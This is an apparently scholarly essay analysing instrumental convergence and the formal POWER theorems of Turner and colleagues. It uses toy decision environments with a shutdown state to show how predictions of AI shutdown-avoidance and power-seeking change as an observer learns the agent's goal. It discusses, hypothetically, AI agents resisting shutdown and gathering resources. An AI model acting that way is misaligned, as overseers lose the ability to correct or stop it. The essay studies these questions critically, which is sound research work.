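# How predictions of AI power-seeking change as the AI's goal becomes better known

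## Power as an average over the goals an AI might have

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve most of the final goals an agent could have. AI safety researchers use it to predict what advanced AI systems would do when nobody knows their goals in advance. One system's goal might be to calculate the digits of pi and another's to make paperclips, but each would get further if it kept running and had more energy and matter. So each has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, perhaps at people's expense. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward a version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual name and form in 2012.

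Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and that this holds for many different final goals and in many different circumstances. He called these values convergent and concluded that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

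Bostrom meant the thesis for an observer in a particular predicament. If designers manage to give a system the goal they chose, an observer who knows that goal can predict that the system will pursue it. If engineers make a digital mind by copying a human brain, the observer can expect something like human motives. Convergent reasons are for the observer who has neither kind of knowledge. They allow some prediction, Bostrom thought, "even if we know virtually nothing about that superintelligence's final goals", though only of the values an agent would pursue and not of the particular steps it would take. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, describe the thesis in the same way, as a claim about what to expect even when the ultimate goals are unknown. (They accept less of it than Bostrom does: they deny that instrumental rationality requires an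 agent to preserve its goals.)

Bostrom's sentence combines the claim that power, resources and the rest would be useful to the agent if it had them with the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the first claim does not imply the second. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, he observes, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might well fail. Whether pursuit is rational depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed and what else it could be doing.

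Some people have objected to Gallow that a superintelligence would find such costs trivial. He replies that a cost is something the agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown. That seems right for costs that depend on the agent's preferences, such as time away from something it would rather do. It is less convincing for the risk of failure, which should shrink as the agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

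Either claim needs a way to weigh goals against each other, because exceptions are easy to find. Gallow imagines an agent whose only aim is to end its own existence, and another that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible and would lose time by stockpiling resources first. He also proves that if two acts in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second. Listing goals on each side therefore doesn't help an observer predict which act the agent will choose.

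The observer needs a goal distribution, which spreads credences (the observer's probabilities) over all the goals the agent might have. Gallow uses one and counts an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. The most developed mathematics of this kind is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Some critics suspect that the prediction of power-seeking comes from reading human instincts into machines, and Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether it has another basis.

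### States, goals and optimal value

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards). The environment has a finite number of states, each a full description of the situation. In every state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Some states are terminal, meaning that no action leads out of them, and shutdown is usually represented as a terminal state.

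In this setting, a goal is a reward function, which assigns each state a number for how much the agent values being in it. This narrow definition leaves out, for example, how the agent reached a state and whether anyone objected.

The agent also has a discount rate, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which sets how much future rewards matter to it. A reward's value is multiplied by γ once for each step until it arrives. If γ is 1/2, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its full value, while if γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third.

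For each goal, a state s has an optimal value, usually written V*(s), which is the maximum discounted reward that an agent with that goal can collect starting from s. Turner and colleagues treat optimal behaviour as a reasonable formal stand-in for high intelligence, but they grant that real systems rarely learn optimal policies.

### The POWER measure

In ordinary speech, a powerful person is someone who can bring about many different things, whichever they happen to want. Philosophers call this the dispositional view of power. Alexander Turner, interviewed on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, pointed out that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power". The formal version averages optimal value over many goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent can achieve one goal from a given state, so the average measures how well it can achieve goals in general.

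The goals in the average have weights, and these come from the goal distribution, which Turner and colleagues describe as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". Someone might know the environment a system will work in without knowing exactly how its developers shaped its rewards, or might be reasoning about future systems whose details nobody has settled yet. The measure itself, which the paper prints in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, is:

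POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over the goal distribution, and R(s) is the reward for the starting state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does, so the reward doesn't reflect the agent's control over the future.

The fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the discounted total into a typical reward per step. If the agent can secure a reward of r at every step from the next one onwards, its discounted total is γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which equals γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by the fraction gives r. Without the fraction, the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1, and nobody could sensibly compare a patient agent's position with an impatient one's. With it, POWER lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

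Suppose the observer knows so little about the agent's goal that they treat each state's reward as an independent random draw, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. A terminal state then has POWER 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent can only take the reward there. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

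Now suppose the agent can visit that other state but must come straight back each time. For an agent that cares about little beyond the next step, POWER is still about 2/3. As the agent becomes more patient, POWER falls towards 7/12, because the agent can collect the other state's reward only every other step. So POWER depends on whether the agent can stay in the states it reaches, as well as on how many it can reach.

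In the formula, the agent makes its best choice for each goal separately, and the observer then averages the results. This order matters because taking the average outside the maximisation amounts to assuming that the agent knows its goal perfectly and the observer does not.

Suppose there are two outcomes, X and Y, and two equally likely goals. One goal gives X a value of 1 and Y a value of 0, and the other does the reverse. An agent that knows its goal gets 1 under either goal, so its average is 1. An agent that had to choose without knowing its goal would average 1/2, whichever outcome it picked. POWER uses the first average, which assumes the agent knows its goal. The uncertainty in the measure is therefore entirely that of the person making the prediction, who could in principle learn the goal without anything changing in the agent.

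### Having more POWER and being the best action

POWER is a property of states, but an observer predicting behaviour needs a measure that applies to actions. Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the probability, under the observer's goal distribution, that the action is optimal for the agent's actual goal. They also define one action as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. Whether an action counts as power-seeking therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with.

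The action that seeks more POWER is often, but not always, the one more likely to be best. In his AXRP interview, Turner imagined someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend an extra moment upgrading the device to reach that spot too. The upgrade gives a little more control over the future, but for nearly every destination the best action is to skip the upgrade and go.

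The paper proves the same point with a numerical example. An agent that weighs the distant future almost as heavily as the present can take one action that leads to a state with POWER 3/4 or another that leads to a state with POWER 2/3. The action leading to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the other with probability 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to three lasting outcomes, and the less powerful state to two of those three. For two-thirds of goals, the agent can reach the best outcome through either state, but going through the more powerful one takes longer.

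The underlying reason is that POWER is a mean, so a few goals with large gains can raise it, whereas optimality probability weights goals by how likely they are and ignores the size of each gain. Suppose three goals are equally likely. Going left is better by 0.9 for one of them, and going right is better by 0.1 for each of the other two. Left is better on average, but the agent has a two-in-three chance of going right. This is Gallow's distinction between usefulness and pursuit, in a form that an observer can calculate. A high POWER for some state is evidence that many goals do well from there, but predicting whether the agent will head for it takes a separate calculation.

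### The fork example

A very small environment is enough to track both quantities. From a start state, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and move to a hub. From the hub it moves to one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and remains there. Under every goal, only the four lasting states (shutdown, A, B and C) can have nonzero reward. The agent is farsighted, with γ so close to 1 that arriving one step later makes practically no difference.

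The observer knows all of this but nothing about the goal, and so treats the four rewards as independent draws from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Shutdown has POWER 1/2, for the reason already given. At the hub, the agent takes the best of three outcomes. The chance that all three rewards fall below x is x³, so the largest reward is 3/4 on average, and this is the hub's POWER.

An agent that knew as little about its goal as the observer does, and could not learn more, would expect 1/2 from the hub, the same as from shutting down. The hub's advantage of 1/4 therefore comes entirely from the agent knowing its goal.

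Each of the four lasting states is equally likely to carry the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4 and staying on is best with probability 3/4. Staying on is therefore convergent by Gallow's test, since with two available actions the probability only has to exceed 1/2. An agent whose goal assigns a reward of 0.8 to shutdown and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 to A, B and C will still shut down at once, and the hub's higher POWER gives it no reason to stay on.

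The probability that staying on is best and the hub's POWER are both 3/4 here, but this is a coincidence of drawing rewards uniformly. If every reward is squared, high values become rarer, but the ranking of the four states stays the same under every goal, so staying on is still best with probability 3/4. The hub's POWER, however, drops to 3/5, and that of shutdown drops to 1/3.

The assumption of farsightedness also matters, because staying on brings its reward one step later than shutting down does. With a discount rate of γ, staying on is best with probability 3γ/4, which is about 0.68 at γ = 0.9. Below γ = 2/3, shutting down is more likely to be best, because the agent discounts the later reward so heavily.

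The figures also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. In the fork, shutdown is one state and staying on leads to three. If the agent could choose among three ways of being switched off, each leaving the world in a different condition that a goal might reward or not, there would be three lasting outcomes on each side, and the probability of staying on would fall to 1/2. Turner discussed a version of this problem in the same AXRP interview, using the video game *Pac-Man*. If the final screen shows the board as it was when the game ended, there are many possible endings, and for most goals a farsighted player does best to stay alive and keep them within reach. That general preference need not appear if every game ends on the same screen.

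None of this settles how a real system would behave, and Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their theorems about "most" goals compare a goal with versions of itself that attach the same rewards to different states, and do not assume that rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The fork example keeps that assumption because it gives definite numbers for an observer who knows nothing about the goal: 1/2 for the POWER of shutdown, 3/4 for the POWER of the hub, and a 3/4 chance that the agent stays on. But the agent has one particular goal throughout, and these three numbers may change as the observer learns which one it is.

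## From every goal to one goal: a worked example

In the fork example, an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal gives it a 3/4 chance of staying on. Suppose the observer then starts to suspect that the agent has a particular goal g, perhaps after talking to the people who built it. Let λ (lambda) be the observer's credence that the agent has g. The remaining 1 − λ stays spread over all goals as before, with each reward drawn independently from 0 to 1. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the observer goes from knowing nothing about the goal to having a point credence, which is a goal distribution that gives a single goal probability 1.

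Both of the observer's measures are averages over goals, so each becomes a weighted average of its old value and its value under g:

POWER = (1 − λ) × (POWER under the uniform distribution) + λ × (normalised optimal value under g)

Chance an action is best = (1 − λ) × (chance under the uniform distribution) + λ × (1 if the action is best for g, 0 if it isn't)

For a single goal, the POWER formula gives the normalised optimal value, which is the optimal value minus the starting state's reward, all multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ. In the fork, where the agent is farsighted, this is the best lasting reward the agent can reach.

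Suppose g gives outcome A a reward of 1 and the other three lasting states 0. The chance that staying on is best is 3/4 + λ/4, which rises steadily to 1 as λ increases. The hub's POWER rises in the same way, while shutdown's POWER falls from 1/2 to 0. For this goal, learning more always strengthens the original prediction.

Now suppose g gives shutdown a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Turner mentioned a goal like this on AXRP, saying that an agent that gets 1 for dying and 0 otherwise does best to die immediately. Turner and colleagues concede, when discussing a small environment from an AI textbook, that a sceptic can always come up with such a goal. A single exception does little to weaken a claim about most goals, but it matters more as the observer becomes more confident that the AI has that goal.

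Shutdown's POWER is now 1/2 + λ/2, and the hub's is 3/4 × (1 − λ). Both equal 0.6 at λ = 1/5, and above that shutdown has more POWER. The chance that staying on is best is also 3/4 × (1 − λ), but the predicted action doesn't change until that chance falls to 1/2, at λ = 1/3.

The two measures therefore disagree over a range of credences. At λ = 1/4, shutdown has POWER 0.625 and the hub has 0.5625, so shutting down is the more POWER-seeking action, but the agent still has a 56% chance of staying on.

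### Why the two thresholds differ

Unlike the chance that an action is best, POWER depends on how much more one option is worth than another under each goal. Averaged over the uniform distribution, the hub is worth 1/4 more than shutdown. Under g, shutdown is worth 1 more than the hub. The POWER threshold is therefore a credence of 1/5 in g, which is a quarter of the credence in everything else.

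To predict the action, the observer only needs to know which action each goal favours. Under the uniform distribution, the goal favours staying on with probability 3/4 and shutting down with probability 1/4, a margin of 1/2. Goal g favours shutting down with certainty, a margin of 1 in the other direction. The two margins cancel when the credence in g is half the credence in the uniform distribution, so the action threshold is 1/3.

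The order of the thresholds depends on how strongly g favours shutdown. Let d be the difference between the reward g gives shutdown and the highest reward it gives A, B or C. The POWER ranking flips at λ = 1/(1 + 4d). The predicted action flips at λ = 1/3 for any d above zero, because an optimal agent acts on a slight preference just as it would on a strong one. The two thresholds coincide when d is 1/2.

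An agent that values shutdown at 0.8 and A, B and C at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 has d = 0.1. For this goal, the POWER ranking flips only at λ = 5/7, or about 0.71. If the observer's credence is between 1/3 and 5/7, the agent will probably shut down even though the hub still has more POWER. An observer who used POWER to predict behaviour would switch predictions too early when shutdown is much better under g than the best alternative, and too late when it is only slightly better.

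### Adding more outcomes

The choice of three outcomes is arbitrary, and an agent in the real world has far more options. With enough of them, the prediction that the agent stays on might hold even when the observer puts substantial credence on the shutdown goal. Suppose staying on leads to k lasting outcomes. If the observer knows nothing about the goal, the probability that the agent stays on is k/(k + 1). If the observer puts credence λ on the goal that rewards only shutdown, the predicted action flips at λ = (k − 1)/(2k), and the POWER ranking flips at λ = (k − 1)/(3k + 1).

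| Outcomes from staying on | Chance of staying on at λ = 0 | POWER ranking flips at | Predicted action flips at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.290 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.329 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.333 | 0.4995 |

Extra outcomes raise the action threshold at first, but never past 1/2. Turner and colleagues correctly point out that adding lasting states pushes the share of goals that avoid shutdown ever closer to 1, but that share applies only to the credence that isn't on g. Even if every other goal favoured staying on, their total probability would be only 1 − λ.

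The POWER threshold levels off sooner, at 1/3. Turner (2019) explains in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that a state's POWER gets closer to 1 as the agent has more options there. Shutdown's POWER starts at 1/2 regardless of the number of alternatives, so the hub's initial lead cannot exceed 1/2.

The same reasoning gives a limit that holds in any environment, at any discount rate, and however the observer spreads the remaining credence over other goals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do normalised optimal value and the chance that an action is best. The goals other than g therefore contribute between 0 and 1 − λ to a state's POWER or to an action's chance of being best. Changing how the observer spreads credence over those goals can't change either measure by more than 1 − λ, which is 0.05 when λ = 0.95.

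The limit also holds however many decisions the agent makes. If only one course of action is optimal for g, the agent follows all of it with probability at least λ. The agent has the same goal throughout, so the observer's uncertainty about that goal doesn't compound with each decision.

That is reassuring about predictions, but less so about safety. If the remaining 5% consists of goals for which the agent would do something terrible, 5% may be far too much. The bound is also little help in determining which of two states has more POWER when g values them almost equally. g settles that ranking regardless of the other goals only if it values one state more than the other by over (1 − λ)/λ, which is about 0.053 at λ = 0.95. If g values them exactly equally, the other goals decide the ranking for any λ below 1.

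### Certainty about the goal

At λ = 1, the average covers only g, so POWER is just g's normalised optimal value. Turner describes POWER as a view from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function, but here the observer knows the reward function exactly. If g rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has POWER 1, the highest possible, and the hub has POWER 0.

In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues assumed independent rewards partly to exclude cases like this. Without the assumption, they wrote, "sufficiently tailored distributions could make any action" count as convergent. Turner gave the example of a world where only candy carries reward, so eating candy must be the action most likely to be optimal. A point credence is the extreme case of a tailored distribution, because it puts all the probability on one goal.

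It also removes a feature that makes POWER resemble ordinary power or money. Under the uniform distribution, an agent has POWER 3/4 at the hub and POWER 1/2 at whichever outcome it moves to, so it has to give up POWER to reach any outcome. Turner compares this to consumers, who earn money to spend it.

Now suppose the observer's credence in the goal that rewards only A increases. The hub's POWER is 3/4 + λ/4 and A's is 1/2 + λ/2, so moving from the hub to A lowers the agent's POWER by (1 − λ)/4. This loss comes entirely from goals under which B or C would have been better than A. As the observer's credence in those goals falls, the loss shrinks, and at λ = 1 the agent can commit to A forever without losing any POWER.

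Behaviour also becomes simpler to predict. If the observer knows g and the environment, and g has a single best action, an optimal agent will take that action. Knowing g screens off the distribution it came from, so how common g is among possible goals adds no information about what the agent will do.

Suppose one observer began with the uniform distribution and another began nearly convinced that the agent wanted A. If both learn that it wants only to shut down, both should predict that it will shut down. Three-quarters of goals in the fork still favour staying on, but that figure no longer helps predict what this agent will do, just as a disease's rarity no longer helps diagnose a patient once a perfectly reliable test has shown that the patient has it.

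This is certainty about the goal the agent actually has, which a developer can lack even when they know exactly which rewards they used in training. In 2023 Turner added a note to his post saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. This criticism doesn't change the arithmetic of λ, but knowing the training reward may be a poor reason for a high λ.

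### Goals close to a known goal

An observer might instead know roughly what every reward is without putting any credence on one exact goal. Suppose the agent's reward for each of the four lasting states is g's reward plus a random amount, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and ε (epsilon). As ε shrinks, all of the observer's credence concentrates around g.

This usually works as hoped. If g gives A a reward of 1 and the other states 0, noise smaller than 1 cannot change which outcome is best, so staying on is certain.

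But suppose g gives all four lasting states a reward of 0.5. The noise alone then decides which is best, and each of the four is equally likely to be best. Staying on is therefore best with probability 3/4, whether ε is a half or a billionth. POWER, however, does depend on ε. The hub has POWER 0.5 + 3ε/4 and shutdown has 0.5 + ε/2, so the gap is ε/4. With ε = 0.01, the observer knows every reward to within 0.01 and the two states differ in POWER by only 0.0025, but the observer can predict the agent's choice no better than someone who knows nothing about its goal.

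The reason is partly geometric. Turner and colleagues prove that, at a given discount rate, the goals for which a course of action is optimal form a cone, so multiplying all of a goal's rewards by the same positive number leaves its best actions unchanged. In the fork, there is one cone for each lasting state, and the four cones meet at the goals that value all the states equally. The noisy goals fill a small box with one corner at g, and the cones divide this box in the same proportions as they would a large one.

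At exactly ε = 0, every choice is optimal, so knowing the goal doesn't help an observer predict what the agent will do. An optimal agent could toss a coin between its two actions and stay on half the time, or pick a lasting state at random and stay on three-quarters of the time.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) studies more generally how optimal behaviour changes as rewards do, to explain erratic behaviour in language models. Changing every reward by at most ε changes the optimal discounted total by at most ε/(1 − γ), or at most ε in POWER's units. The optimal action can change more abruptly. If two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either one the only optimal choice. If instead a single action is best for g and for every goal near it, choices are stable, and when the agent has finitely many actions, a small enough change in the rewards doesn't alter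 them at all.

The simplest example may be one in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), where an agent on a line receives a reward of c times its position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Changing c from 5 to 4.9 doesn't affect which way it should go, but changing c from 0.05 to −0.05 reverses the direction.

Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards come from a continuous distribution, ties between different optimal courses have probability zero. Goals that people write down are more likely to produce ties, because they usually mention a few things and ignore the rest. For example, a goal that rewards only making coffee gives zero reward to a great many states without coffee. Xu finds ties in the training of language models too. If a model gets a reward only for a correct final answer, every chain of reasoning that reaches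 the answer earns the same amount, and a small extra penalty for length can change which kind of reasoning is optimal.

Additional outcomes matter here only if they tie for best. If g gives shutdown and A a reward of 1 and gives B and C nothing, adding a little noise to g makes the agent stay on with probability 1/2. The agent can still reach B and C, but neither is best under any goal close to g. If B also ties for best, the probability rises to 2/3. Instrumental convergence can therefore persist even when a goal is known very precisely, but only among options to which that goal gives nearly equal reward.

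A small known preference for shutdown can eliminate the agent's tendency to stay on. Suppose g gives shutdown a reward that is d higher than the rewards for A, B and C, which are equal. If d is larger than ε, shutdown is always the best action despite the noise, and the chance of staying on drops from 3/4 to zero. If d is half of ε, the agent stays on with a probability of about 27%. Shutting down becomes the likelier action once d passes about a quarter of ε, which is also where the POWER ranking flips. A preference for A larger than ε would make staying on certain. The observer therefore needs to compare their remaining uncertainty about the rewards with the margin by which the known goal favours its best action, because even precise estimates of the rewards won't settle the prediction if the margin is smaller than their error.

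The agent's choice at a near-tie hardly matters in terms of g. Turner and colleagues cite an older result that an agent optimising a reward function within ε of the right one loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in discounted reward, or about 2ε per step. However, people may care a great deal whether the agent shuts down, even if it makes little difference in terms of g. If a designer made an agent perfectly neutral about shutdown and then got the rewards slightly wrong, the agent would lose very little by its own standard but could still resist being switched off.

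It is less clear how far this applies to real systems. The 3/4 figure for ε of a billionth assumes an agent that always acts on any difference in reward, however tiny. Xu also considers agents trained with entropy regularisation, which gives them a bonus for keeping some randomness in their choices. Their behaviour changes gradually as rewards change, but it is somewhat less optimal. Differences in reward far smaller than the bonus would barely influence such an agent, so the noise in the fork would no longer decide what it did.

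### Whether seeking POWER becomes a tautology

With a broad goal distribution, an agent can act optimally without seeking POWER, as when a traveller teleports straight to their destination instead of first upgrading the teleporter. When all credence is on a single goal g, POWER is the optimal value for g with one term removed. This similarity does not by itself mean that an optimal agent seeks POWER by definition. If it did, predicting that the agent will seek POWER would be uninformative.

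This is very nearly right. The exception comes from the removed term. An agent choosing between next states picks the one with the highest optimal value, V*, and that value includes the reward for being in the next state itself. POWER leaves this reward out. Rearranging the POWER formula, with g as the only goal, gives this for a next state s′:

(1 − γ) · V*(s′) = (1 − γ) · R(s′) + γ · POWER(s′)

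The agent tries to make the left side as large as possible, so it gives the next reward a weight of 1 − γ and POWER a weight of γ.

Suppose the AI can choose between two options. The first gives a reward of 1 once, then 0 forever, and the second gives 0 once, then 0.4 forever. The first leads to a state with POWER 0, because no reward follows the initial 1, and the second leads to a state with POWER 0.4. These values are the same at every discount rate, so choosing the second option is always more POWER-seeking.

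At γ = 0.5, the first option is worth 1 in total and the second is worth 0.4, because the later rewards add up to 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …). So the agent takes the immediate reward and ends up in the state with less POWER. At γ = 0.9, the second option is worth 3.6, so the agent takes it instead. The agent's choice switches at γ = 5/7.

POWER leaves out a state's own reward because an agent already in that state gets the reward whatever it does next. But one step earlier, when the agent is choosing whether to enter the state, the reward matters to that choice.

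For a patient agent, seeking POWER differs only slightly from acting optimally for a known goal. With rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent passes up at most (1 − γ)/γ of POWER in a single choice. That limit is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. In the fork, γ is practically 1, so the two are equivalent.

At point credence, the claim that an optimal agent seeks POWER can be false if the agent is impatient, so it isn't strictly a tautology. But where it is true, it is true because POWER then just measures how well the agent can do by its own goal, so it gives the observer no prediction they couldn't have worked out from g directly. The claim that most goals favour staying on has more content, because it depends on how the environment is built and can fail, as it can in a version of *Pac-Man* where every game ends on the same screen.

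The change in meaning is easiest to see with the agent that wants only to shut down. Turner and colleagues start from the everyday observation that a deactivated agent can't influence the future and so has no power. But when the observer is certain of this agent's goal, shutting down is the action that seeks the most POWER.

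## The power-seeking theorems when the reward function is known

Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not hinge on such uncertainty" about the reward function, because the results also apply to point credences. The theorems can start from a single goal, but their conclusions cover a whole family of related goals. They are therefore compatible with the fact that an observer who is certain that an agent wants only to shut down must conclude that shutting down is its most POWER-seeking action.

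Turner and colleagues wanted to show that keeping options open is best for more goals than closing them off, without first choosing a probability distribution over goals. They needed a family of goals because putting all credence on a single, suitably chosen goal can make nearly any action certain to be best.

The method is to take a goal and reassign its rewards to different states in every possible way. All the versions together make up the goal's orbit. In the fork example, take the goal that values shutdown at 0.8 and A, B and C at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1. There are 24 ways to distribute these four numbers over the four lasting states. Shutdown gets the 0.8 in six of them, and the other 18 make staying on optimal. (This count leaves the start and the hub alone, whereas a full orbit moves rewards among all states.)

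The same reshuffling works on a goal distribution if it swaps the states' rewards in the same way under every goal. In the paper's sense, one state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, the distributions that give the first state strictly more POWER are at least as numerous as those that give it strictly less. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit.

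### A vote among eight goals

The paper's main example is an environment with eight states. From the start state, the agent can shut down for good or enter a left or right room, neither of which it can leave. Each room has an entrance state, which the agent passes through once, and two further states, called L1 and L2 in the left room and R1 and R2 in the right. In the right room, the agent can stay in either R1 or R2 or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in L1, but if it visits L2 it has to return to L1 on the next step.

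Suppose we count how many goals favor R1 and how many favor shutdown, using the eight goals that give one state a reward of 1 and every other state 0. These eight goals form a single orbit.

| State the goal rewards | POWER of R1 | POWER of shutdown | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | R1 |
| R2 | 1 | 0 | R1 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 1 | Shutdown |
| Any of the other five | 0 | 0 | Neither |

R1 has more POWER than shutdown under two goals, and shutdown has more under one, the goal that rewards only shutdown. The two states have equal POWER under the other five goals because the agent can't reach the rewarded state from either place. Turner and colleagues point out that the goal rewarding only shutdown gives shutdown the maximum POWER, and they ask in what sense shutdown could then have less POWER than a state with more options. They answer by comparing how many goals give each state more POWER.

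Whichever goal the orbit starts from, at least as many goals in it give R1 more POWER than shutdown as give shutdown more POWER than R1. If a goal gives shutdown more POWER, swapping the rewards of the two states reverses the ranking. After the swap, the agent can get by staying at R1 what it previously got from shutting down, and shutdown offers only what the agent could already have had by staying at R1.

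Swapping the rewards of R1 and shutdown turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours R1. No two goals turn into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original goal. But some goals that favour R1 have no counterpart that favours shutdown. For example, the swap leaves the goal that rewards only R2 unchanged, and that goal still favours R1. The general theorem applies the same argument to any two states where, after relabelling, the options at one include a copy of the options at the other.

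An option can win the vote even when most goals give the agent no reason to prefer it. Consider the eight goals that each give one state a reward of 0 and every other state a reward of 1. R1 beats shutdown by one vote to none, because the agent prefers R1 only under the goal that gives shutdown 0. Under the other seven goals it is indifferent, even when R1 is the state with a reward of 0, since it can move on to R2.

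A similar theorem covers the agent's choice of action. Among the goals that reward a single state, three favour going right over shutting down and one favours shutting down. The three include the goal that rewards the right-hand entrance. When going right is compared with going left, three goals favour each. The theorem allows this tie because it guarantees only that at least as many goals favour the side with more options as favour the other side. In some other orbits, more goals favour going right than going left.

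A majority for each pair of states also doesn't imply a majority for the full ranking, as Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote. By their theorem, most goal distributions put shutdown below L1, and most put L1 below R1. Among the single-state goals, only those that reward L1 or L2 put shutdown strictly below L1, and only those that reward R1 or R2 put L1 strictly below R1. So none of the eight goals strictly ranks all three states in that order.

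### What the vote implies about one goal

Suppose the observer has credence p in the goal that rewards only shutdown and divides the remaining credence equally among the other seven single-state goals. Shutdown then has POWER p and R1 has POWER 2(1 − p)/7. Shutdown has more POWER than R1 when p is above 2/9, a threshold like the one in the fork example.

The theorem is true at every value of p. The observer's goal distribution has an orbit of eight members, each of which gives credence p to a different single-state goal. When p is between 2/9 and 1, R1 has more POWER under seven of these distributions, and shutdown has more under the eighth, which is the observer's own. At p = 1, R1 and shutdown tie under five of the seven, so R1 has more POWER under two distributions and shutdown under one, as the table shows.

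Turner and colleagues are right that the theorem doesn't need an uncertain observer. But an observer who knows the goal can't use it to predict what the agent will do. The theorem implies that at least as many reshuffled versions of the goal favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer, and the known goal itself could favour either state.

The count does settle the comparison for the observer's own beliefs when their orbit has only one member, since that member can't be in the minority. Turner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the observer treats each state's reward as an independent draw from the same distribution, because reshuffling rewards among the states then leaves those beliefs unchanged. A single known goal has a one-member orbit only if it values every state equally. In that case every state has the same POWER and every action is optimal, so the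 comparison is a tie.

These votes count against other final states as well as shutdown. One corollary in the paper is that, for most goals, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will not end up staying in any given state if it could stay in at least two others. Its example is a robot in a room, which tends not to idle forever at one particular spot. In the fork, 18 of the 24 versions of a goal avoid shutdown, 18 avoid A, and the same is true of B and C. The agent must still end up in one of the four, and if the observer knows that it values A most, the 18 versions that avoid A are no reason to doubt that it will go there.

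The vote would suit an observer who knew the list of rewards but not which state got which. An observer who knows the goal also knows how the rewards are assigned to states.

### Whether permuted goals matter to an actual agent

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He considers an agent in the eight-state environment that values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2, R1 and R2 at 1, and the other three states at 0. This agent will shut down. It would go right if shutdown and R2 traded values, and left if shutdown and L1 did. But the agent acts on the values it has, so Thorstad calls facts about reshuffled values "motivationally inert".

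The orbit contains 1,680 distinct arrangements of the eight numbers. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, 1,210 of these (72%) make it stay on, 321 make it shut down and 149 leave it indifferent. Although most arrangements make the agent stay on, this agent is certain to shut down.

Thorstad also doubts that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. If it could have, the count might still matter, because the agent would be lucky to want shutdown, and developers who trained many such agents should expect a lot of them to resist it. He gives the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Being able to swap the two numbers on paper doesn't show that he could easily have grown up with the swapped values.

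Giving him more crimes to choose from raises the fraction of arrangements of his values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the fraction would be three-quarters, the same as in the fork, and a longer list of crimes would bring it closer to 1.

The example shows that the number of bad arrangements is different from the chance of getting one, which depends on how the agent got its values and what could have gone wrong. Suppose the only possible mistake in building Thorstad's shutdown-seeking agent is that two states, picked at random, swap rewards. Of the 28 possible swaps, 21 leave shutdown with its reward of 3, so the agent still shuts down 75% of the time after one such mistake. Only 19% of the full orbit favours shutdown. The environment and the goal are the same in both calculations, which differ only in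 the errors they assume are likely.

Thorstad goes further and argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to learn that removing itself is better than disempowering humanity. The example of the old lady does little to support this, because people have long experience of raising children who don't rob old ladies but no comparable experience with superintelligent agents. But his criticism of the count doesn't depend on this optimism, so I see no need to accept them together.

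Turner and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in the environments their theorems cover. But they add that "we have prior information", because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a version of the goal that avoids harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how designers fail, and the theorems do not model designers.

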